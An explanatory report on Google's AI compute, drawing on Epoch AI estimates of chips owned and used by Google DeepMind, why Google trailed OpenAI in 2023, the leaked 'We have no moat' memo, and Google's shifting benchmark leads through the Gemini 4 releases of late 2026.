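# Google's compute advantage and its delayed lead in frontier AI

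## How much compute does Google have, and how much of it goes to Gemini?

Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, most of it in chips of its own design. Google formed its AI lab, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, in April 2023 by merging two of the field's best-known research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. More computing power has generally meant better models, but in 2023 Google was behind OpenAI, the far smaller company that makes ChatGPT. Google took the lead in 2025, lost it within months, and returned to contention with Gemini 4 in autumn 2026. Part of the reason Google has not led consistently may be that much of its computing power does not go to Gemini.

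### Chips, and a unit for counting them

Compute means computing power. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most of the world's supply consists of graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. An AI lab uses these chips to run experiments and train models. Training means adjusting billions of a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it takes more compute as they ask more questions. The same chips can do all of this work, so a lab with a popular product has to decide how many to set aside for research.

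Google's own chip is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. The project began in 2013, after Google's engineers calculated that a few minutes of voice search per user per day would force the company to double its data centres if it kept using ordinary processors. The first TPUs entered service in 2015 and could run models but not train them. The second generation, in 2017, could do both, and Google began renting TPUs to outside customers in 2018. Google designs the architecture but buys the finished chips from Broadcom, an American chip designer that handles the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU, which came out in 2025, compared with a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for Nvidia's B200, a chip of similar rated speed.

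Epoch AI adds up these different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic (calculations on low-precision numbers) by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* rates a seventh-generation TPU at about 2.3 H100e.

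H100e reflects only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. It leaves out how much memory the chip has, how fast data moves in and out of that memory, the quality of the software, and how well thousands of chips work together over a network. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for other uses. Because Google's fleet is mostly TPUs and OpenAI's is mostly Nvidia chips, a gap of ten or twenty per cent between them in H100e means little.

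### What Google owns

Google doesn't publish how many chips it has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch estimates that all Chinese companies combined had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

The TPU part of that estimate starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, and its managers said that custom AI chips made up around 65% of such revenue, or $13 billion. Google was by far the largest customer, with perhaps $12 billion of it. Epoch then works out what each TPU generation costs to make, adds Broadcom's probable margin of about 60%, and divides the spending by the resulting prices. For the Nvidia chips it relies on analysts' estimates that Google accounts for 8% or 9% of Nvidia's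 data-centre sales. The result is 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips. The total is 4.98 million, with a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million, and TPUs make up three quarters of it. (The parts do not quite add up because each figure is the median of its own simulation.)

Each of these steps could introduce error, but not enough to move Google out of first place. Meta, another of the four largest owners, had about 2.3 million.

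### How much of it DeepMind uses

Google has many uses for 5 million H100e. It rents chips to other firms, among them Anthropic, a direct competitor of Gemini. It also runs machine learning for advertising, search, maps, translation and self-driving cars. To find what remains for the lab, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes a calculation with three inputs:

4.98 million owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

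The 0.69 factor accounts for the delay between Broadcom or Nvidia booking a sale and the chip starting work, which Epoch assumes is between half a quarter and two quarters. The delay matters because Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e in a single year, so a large share of its chips had not yet been installed. About 3.42 million H100e were running.

The 46% is harder to pin down. It starts from the one thing Google has disclosed. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that around half of its machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025, and for 2026 the company expected just over half. Whether that means half of the electricity, half of the money or half of the processing speed is unclear. Nor does the split separate Gemini from everything else, since Google Cloud also runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch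 therefore needs DeepMind's share of each half, and uses 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the rest:

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Both of those shares are informed guesses. The Cloud half is about 1.7 million H100e in operation. Google was probably third in the business market, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's inference for all its customers likely took less than 1 million H100e, so Gemini's business customers probably needed less than that. Giving them 35% of the Cloud half comes to about 0.6 million.

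The evidence on how Google uses the other half, which doesn't go to Cloud, is mixed. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion for 2025 in a cost item that consists mainly of shared AI research and development. That is not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D, and Google gets its chips more cheaply. Epoch tentatively infers that DeepMind had about 1 million H100e for research and training alone. That would use up the whole 57%, leaving nothing for the Gemini chatbot or the AI summaries in Google Search. The research firm SemiAnalysis has given an even higher estimate, attributing about 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training, which would be four fifths of the non-Cloud half.

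The main reason to doubt such numbers is that Google's advertising business may also need many chips. Meta has similar advertising revenue, and its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, seem to use about half of its running chips, or about 0.8 million H100e. If Google's equivalent systems use as many, at most 0.9 million of the 1.7 million H100e outside Cloud remain for DeepMind, a little over half. Epoch's estimate of 57% is a reasonable compromise between the two lines of argument, but it could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

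If DeepMind used 20% of the Cloud half of Google's compute and 40% of the rest, the low ends of Epoch's ranges, it had about 1.0 million H100e. If it used 60% and 80%, the high ends, it had 2.4 million. The uncertainty in these two guesses alone accounts for most of the published 90% interval, 1.01 to 2.55 million. It is also unclear which work to count as the lab's, because DeepMind's researchers do some work that ends up in Google's older products, and Epoch does not try to separate it out.

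### Beside the other labs

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so a fair comparison counts all the compute each lab can use, owned or rented. The table gives Epoch's estimates for research, training and inference combined, in millions of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
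| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) |

OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 is slightly higher than DeepMind's, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes only a possible "narrow lead". If the two estimates are independent, their uncertainty ranges imply a roughly two-in-five chance that DeepMind had more. OpenAI's range is narrower because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Google has published nothing comparable for DeepMind.

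The two totals also cover slightly different things. DeepMind's includes the chips on which Google Cloud runs Gemini for businesses. OpenAI's probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, to about 2.2 million, but they were used only for inference. The order may be reversed for compute used to develop new models. OpenAI used about half of its compute, some 0.9 million H100e, for research and training in 2025, and Epoch thinks it quite plausible that DeepMind had more than that for the same purpose.

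A year earlier, DeepMind had the higher median estimate, 420,000 to OpenAI's 386,000, but this is weak evidence because Google did not disclose its Cloud split for 2024. Epoch took the share it had derived for 2025, widened the range to between 25% and 75%, and applied it to the smaller fleet Google had then, which Epoch describes in its documentation as "a fairly unprincipled guess". The growth rates are slightly more reliable. OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 during 2025, while Google's whole fleet grew by a factor of 3.7, so DeepMind would have needed a growing share of Google's chips to keep pace.

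All of the labs have expanded since. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, for $920 million a month. Epoch believes these are recent Nvidia chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, a small addition to Google's fleet of 5 million. Still, the deal suggests that Google, the largest owner of AI chips in the world, did not have enough of its own for everything it wanted to do.

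### The gap in the record for 2023

The data are poorest for 2023, the year Google most clearly trailed. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of that year, based on a disclosed capacity of 0.2 gigawatts. That capacity is rounded so heavily that the true value could be a quarter higher or lower.

There is no published estimate of the same kind for Google, but the chip data allow a rough one. Epoch AI's median figures for quarterly TPU deliveries from November 2022 to the end of 2023 add up to about 207,000 H100e. Nvidia delivered about 1.2 million H100e outside China in 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI puts Google's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 8% and extends that figure back to 2023 with extra uncertainty, which would add roughly 100,000 H100e. Google would then have owned about 300,000 H100e at the end of 2023, three times what OpenAI was using. The real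 figure was higher, because this sum leaves out every TPU Google received before November 2022, and it had been installing them for seven years by then. Those older TPUs were slow compared with an H100, so it is hard to say how much they would add.

DeepMind's share of that fleet is not publicly known. If installation took a quarter, fewer than 200,000 of the 300,000 H100e would have been running at the end of the year, because deliveries were rising so fast. Excluding the older TPUs, DeepMind would have needed more than half of Google's working chips to match OpenAI. It may have had that share, but Google's total compute is not enough to show that DeepMind had more than OpenAI in 2023.

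Google is far ahead in compute owned. At the end of 2025 it held nearly three times as much as OpenAI rented from all its suppliers. But Google's frontier lab used about as much compute as OpenAI, or perhaps a little less. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) could not determine which of the two had more, and the fuller September estimates don't settle it either. How Google divides its chips among Gemini, its older products and its cloud customers therefore matters about as much as how many it has.

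## Why did Google trail OpenAI in 2023?

Google trailed OpenAI in 2023 mainly because of decisions it had made before ChatGPT came out. By August 2022 OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which took roughly eight times as much computation as Google's largest known model. Google probably had enough chips to train a model on that scale, but it had divided them among several teams, and a co-founder later said the company had not taken large language models seriously enough.

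### What Google had before ChatGPT

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots, and published it in 2017. A transformer compares every word in a passage with the other words at the same time, which suits AI chips because they do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer.

Google was also early with chatbots. It announced Meena shortly before the Covid pandemic and advertised that it had 1.7 times the capacity of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 8.5 times as much training data. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) describes Meena as briefly the best large language model in the world. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than 65 times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as Meena.

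Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, wrote an internal memo called "Meena Eats the World". He predicted that language models would become part of many areas of people's lives and dominate the use of the world's computing power. Patel and Nishball report that Google's key decision-makers mostly ignored the memo or laughed at it.

Google kept building larger models. LaMDA, a later chatbot, had 137 billion parameters. PaLM, a general language model from 2022, had 540 billion, three times as many as GPT-3. But Google did not turn any of them into a widely available chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

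### From ChatGPT to the merger

Google introduced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bard at first ran on a small version of LaMDA and made many factual errors. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. By early May, Microsoft's search engine Bing was using OpenAI's technology, while Google had announced plans to add Bard to its search engine but hadn't yet done so (Daniel, 2023, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*).

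On 20 April Google announced that it was merging Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Google Brain was part of Google Research, which developed the transformer. DeepMind, in London, was known for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. *Playing catch up in A.I.* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, became chief executive of the combined lab. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, gave up managing large teams and became chief scientist.

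GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. That puts the end of training in early August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's release. Google could rush out a chatbot within three months of ChatGPT because it already had LaMDA. But it had no model of GPT-4's size ready, and training one takes months even after a lab has set aside the chips.

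### The largest training runs

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains. Reading a token and making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

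PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the same figure and figures for several earlier models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from which chips OpenAI used and for how long.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
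|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch labels its GPT-4 estimate low-precision, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Outsiders guessed at the time that OpenAI used 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do about 300 trillion operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve between a third and a half of that. The total would then be between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if Epoch's figure is twice the true one, GPT-4 took four times as much compute as PaLM.

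Google probably had enough chips to match GPT-4's training run. The 25,000 A100s used for that run are worth about 8,000 H100e, a small fraction of the 300,000 or more that Google probably owned by the end of 2023. Google would have had to start in 2022, when its fleet was certainly smaller, and nobody has published an estimate for that year, but the run would have used those chips for only a few months. Once Google did concentrate its chips, it quickly caught up in training compute. Epoch estimates that the largest of the first Gemini models, released in December 2023, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4.

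Pooling the compute that Google and DeepMind had used to train their big models separately wouldn't have been enough to match GPT-4. PaLM, LaMDA and Gopher together took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's total. Google would also have had to take chips away from smaller experiments or from other parts of the company.

### Why Google didn't go bigger

There is good evidence that Google split its people and chips between too many projects. When Google announced the merger, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that putting the talent into "one focused team", backed by Google's computing resources, would significantly speed up progress. His statement is evidence from the time, although any company announcing a reorganisation would say something similar.

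Dean has since been blunter. He recalled in *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, an interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, that Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind all had their own language or multimodal models (which handle images as well as text). He wrote a one-page memo saying that the company was "being stupid" to fragment its resources, and it led to the Gemini project. Dean remembered the memo as half a page in a May 2026 conversation, The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Google has not released the memo, so the only account of it is Dean's recollection. Dean and the others in that conversation were leading Gemini by then, and had some reason to remember the merger as the right decision.

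A related explanation is that OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one model, whereas Google Brain gave each researcher a quota of compute. The Latent Space interviewers had heard this from a former OpenAI vice-president who later worked at Google, and when they put it to Dean, he said he would "somewhat agree". Quotas let many people try ideas, which makes sense if nobody knows which one will work, but they are a serious handicap if the best idea is to train one very large model, since no individual's quota will cover it.

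Google's leaders also underestimated how much scale would matter. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford in December 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said that the company hadn't taken the transformer all that seriously and hadn't necessarily invested in scaling up the compute. This explanation fits the training figures better than the split between the labs does, because it would explain why even the labs' combined runs were so much smaller than GPT-4's. It also fits the reception of Shazeer's memo. But both accounts were given in hindsight. Brin was speaking eight years after the transformer paper, and Patel and Nishball wrote about the memo in August 2023, when ChatGPT's success was already clear.

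Brin said Google also held back because it was "too scared" to offer chatbots to the public, since they "say dumb things". Bard's errors showed that this worry was reasonable. Alba and Love wrote in 2023 that Google's employees felt the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT, which suggests that it had been stricter before. Some people also complained that Google had become slow in general. Mollman (2023), in *Former Googler pulls back the curtain on a bureaucratic 'maze'*, reported that Praveen Seshadri, a software engineer who left in January 2023, described the whole company as a bureaucratic maze.

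Caution can explain why ChatGPT came before Bard. It explains less well why GPT-4 was so much larger than PaLM, since Google could have trained a huge model without releasing it, and OpenAI itself held GPT-4 back for seven months. Caution may still have contributed indirectly, because a company with no plans to release a chatbot has less reason to spend heavily on one.

Another common explanation is that Google feared for its search business, but there is little evidence that this determined what it did. The incentive was real, because Google makes much of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on them. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball wondered whether Google was willing to release strong models without protecting its existing business, but they were speculating about the future. Brin did not mention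 search when he listed the company's mistakes.

### "We have no moat"

While Google was reorganising to build larger models, one of its engineers was arguing that large models were a mistake. Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, posted a memo on an internal Google system in early April 2023. According to *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), colleagues shared it thousands of times. Someone then put it on a public Discord server, and SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Sernau thought that neither company had a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors away, because volunteers with cheap hardware were about to overtake them both.

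His argument began with LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights (the trained parameters) only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. The models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, far fewer than PaLM had. Within weeks, people were running a LLaMA model on a laptop and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer.

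They could also modify the models cheaply, using a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

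A matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns has about 26 million entries. If B has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns, together they have about 82,000 entries, or 1/320 as many. LoRA works because adapting a trained model to a new task usually requires only a fairly simple change, which the two thin matrices can capture. It also needs much less memory, because the computer has to keep extra information only about the numbers it is adjusting. In March 2023 one developer used LoRA to fine-tune a LLaMA model within hours on a single gaming GPU.

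Sernau thought these small changes would add up. People could share their LoRA updates and build on each other's, while a company that trained a new giant model from scratch would have to throw away its previous improvements. He complained that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters, the size of PaLM.

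His best-known example was Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that university researchers fine-tuned for about $300. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the memo's chart of the scores GPT-4 gave to several models' answers. ChatGPT scored 100%, Bard 93%, Vicuna 92% and the original LLaMA 68%. Sernau admitted that the method was suspect, but he also cited a test with human judges. More than half the time, they either preferred a $100 model called Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference.

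He concluded that Google should concentrate on small models that it could improve quickly, publish the weights of some of them, and learn from outsiders' work. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

The argument had two problems even in 2023. The $300 paid only for Vicuna's fine-tuning, and Meta had already paid much more to train LLaMA. The fine-tuning also used conversations that users had copied from ChatGPT. Vicuna therefore depended on one large company for its weights and another for its examples, and it is hard to see how projects like it could have overtaken either.

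The memo was one employee's opinion. SemiAnalysis published it but said that it disagreed, as did the other researchers it had asked. In August Patel and Nishball went further, writing that open-source researchers with few chips were wasting their time fine-tuning models for leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. Hassabis told The Verge in July that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he hadn't read it in detail.

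### How well the memo has held up

Sernau overestimated how good the open models of 2023 were. Three years later, Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, ran the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. This version came out in July 2023 and had 70 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Vicuna. It scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, scored 75.7. Judges who thought Vicuna or Koala was nearly as good as ChatGPT may have been responding mainly to the models' style.

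He was closer to right in predicting that open-weight models would stay close to the best closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. Open models took only eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and about five or six months to match the leading closed models of late 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026 by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that on a different index in October,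 Kimi was slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind only one closed model.

The real gap may be wider than three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and open models seem to benefit more from this. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored higher on their own tests.

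The best open models come from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, rather than from the people Sernau expected, as the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) shows. The models are also large. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, five times as many as PaLM. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016. Only a rich organisation can now train a leading model, although one person with a good laptop can still adapt one.

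Customers have also been willing to pay for closed models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by more than $65 billion between May 2025 and August 2026. The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and many customers would rather pay than wait a few months for an open model that can do them. Sernau had assumed instead that free models would soon be good enough for whatever people wanted to do.

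The record of open-weight models does support one part of Sernau's case, that a large stock of chips offers limited protection. Chinese companies together owned only a small share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet a year later a Chinese model was about three months behind the best in the world. This is partly because catching up takes fewer resources than leading. Cloutier and colleagues describe how rivals work out what a leading lab has done and copy it, sometimes by training on its model's answers. Google was in a different position in 2023, since it had far more chips than its rivals and had invented much of the technology.

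## When did Google take the lead, and did it keep it?

Google has led the field several times since 2023 but has never stayed ahead for long. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in the best-known ranking of chatbots in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same that November. Rivals overtook both within months, and Google spent most of 2026 behind Anthropic and OpenAI. At the end of November 2026, Gemini 4 models held the top three places in a ranking based on users' votes, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score on a broad set of tests.

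### Measuring the lead

The ranking based on votes comes from Arena, a website formerly called LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores that work like chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

The differences at the top are small. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's results. By the formula, voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Fable's only about 53% of the time. The votes also show what people like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do, because few visitors will check every step of a long proof or run a large program before voting.

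The composite index that journalists quote most often is the Intelligence Index, published by the research firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Version 5, from October 2026, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The choice of tests can change how models rank. In late September, Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level on 53 points. A month later, on version 5, Argon had 50 and Astra 57. Scores from different versions can't be compared, because the firm replaces tests when models get too good at them or when companies might be training for them. It had already dropped a well-known science test in September because the best models had almost no room left to improve on it.

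Other tests measure single skills, such as fixing bugs in real software. Models have different strengths, so the rankings on these tests often differ from each other and from the overall rankings. When version 5 came out, six models were first on at least one of its nine tests. Argon was first at automating office tasks, although five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had higher overall scores.

### The first Gemini

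Google announced the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, in three sizes called Ultra, Pro and Nano. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the company trained the models on two generations of TPU, v4 and v5e, and spread Ultra's training across several data centres.

Google's main claim was that Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. That was slightly above the estimated 89.8% for human experts and well above the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But the two companies had tested their models differently. OpenAI showed GPT-4 five example questions and then took its answer. Google had Ultra reason through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise, it used the answer Ultra gave without sampling.

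| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 attempts, with Google's voting rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 on MMLU with Google's method but lower with the ordinary one. The technical report included all four scores, but Google's announcement compared Ultra's better score with GPT-4's worse one. The fairest reading is that Ultra roughly matched GPT-4 on MMLU, nine months after GPT-4's release.

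Google put the middle-sized Pro model into Bard in December 2023, but the public couldn't use Ultra until 8 February 2024, when Google released it to paying subscribers. Versions of GPT-4 stayed first in LMArena's ranking until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed them in March. Google first topped the ranking in August 2024, with an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but OpenAI retook first place within weeks.

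### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google a longer lead. It came out on 25 March 2025 and went straight to first on LMArena, about 40 points ahead of xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The gap was unusually large, though it meant winning only about 56% of votes against either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini. It was weaker at coding, scoring 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, where Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 70.3%.

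Google described the training in another technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The company used TPU v5p chips in pods of 8,960, with each pod providing roughly 4,000 H100e of computing power, and connected several pods in different data centres for a single training run. With so many chips, some are always failing, but Google's software could drop the affected group and continue within tens of seconds at about 97% of normal speed, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token and needs less computation than its full size would suggest. Google also used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason at length before answering.

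How long Google's lead lasted depends on the measure. OpenAI's o3 came out on 16 April, three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 20.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. In May, Anthropic extended its lead in coding with Claude Opus 4, which scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Google stayed first on LMArena for more than four months, helped by two updates, until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

Google's next lead was broader and came with Gemini 3 Pro, which it trained entirely on TPUs and released on 18 November 2025. It was the first model to pass 1500 points on LMArena, with a score of 1501. It scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 26.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and led the Artificial Analysis index by 73 to 70. However, it was slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 in coding, scoring 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified against Claude's 77.2%.

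About two weeks after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told staff to put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

Google soon began to lose its lead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified six days after Gemini 3 Pro came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, and by January it was narrowly first on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index. Gemini 3 Pro kept first place on LMArena until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed it. Later that month, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned Google to first place on the Artificial Analysis index, but OpenAI tied it about two weeks later.

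### Seven months without a new flagship

Google did not release another top-tier model until the end of September. Its rivals released several.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. It was evidence that Anthropic's best model was well ahead of Google's. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. IT之家 reported that Fable 5 was first on Arena in the week ending 2 August. Anthropic had the top four places and the Chinese company Alibaba had the fifth, so no Google model was in the top five. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first in July, followed by Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

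In *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) reported for Reuters that Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it still trailing rivals in areas such as coding. The report relied on two anonymous sources, but public test results also suggest that Google was behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4% on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether a model can complete technical tasks by typing commands into a computer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both released by the end of September, scored 59% and 64%.

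Meanwhile, Google improved Flash, its line of smaller, cheaper models. By September, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, well above the 30 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger model from February. That was good progress for a cheap model, but it didn't put Google back in the lead. Gemini 3.8 Flash entered Arena's text ranking in eighth place in the first week of September, when Anthropic held the top three places for both text and code, according to IT之家. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported that Anthropic also held first place on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the version then in use.

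### Gemini 4

Google then released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks: Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Google developed Carbon from Argon, then adapted Carbon to make Hydrogen and Neon, as 字母榜's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026) explained from Google's own documents. The quick releases therefore don't mean that Google trained four large models from scratch in seven weeks.

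Argon brought Google level with OpenAI's best model on the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, with 53 points, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes much of the gain to better performance on multi-step tasks and fewer hallucinations, in which a model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer. On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, Argon took the lead with 1525 points, passing Claude Opus 5.5, which had just reached first place with 1509 (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*).

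On the harder version 5 of the index, Argon fell to sixth, but Carbon took first place the day after that version came out. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, and the best score on four of the nine tests: two of knowledge and reasoning, one of scientific research and one of office automation. Carbon was much less likely than its rivals to guess when it didn't know a fact, with a hallucination rate of 11% compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It was weaker on long office projects, where it trailed models from Meta, xAI and Moonshot AI.

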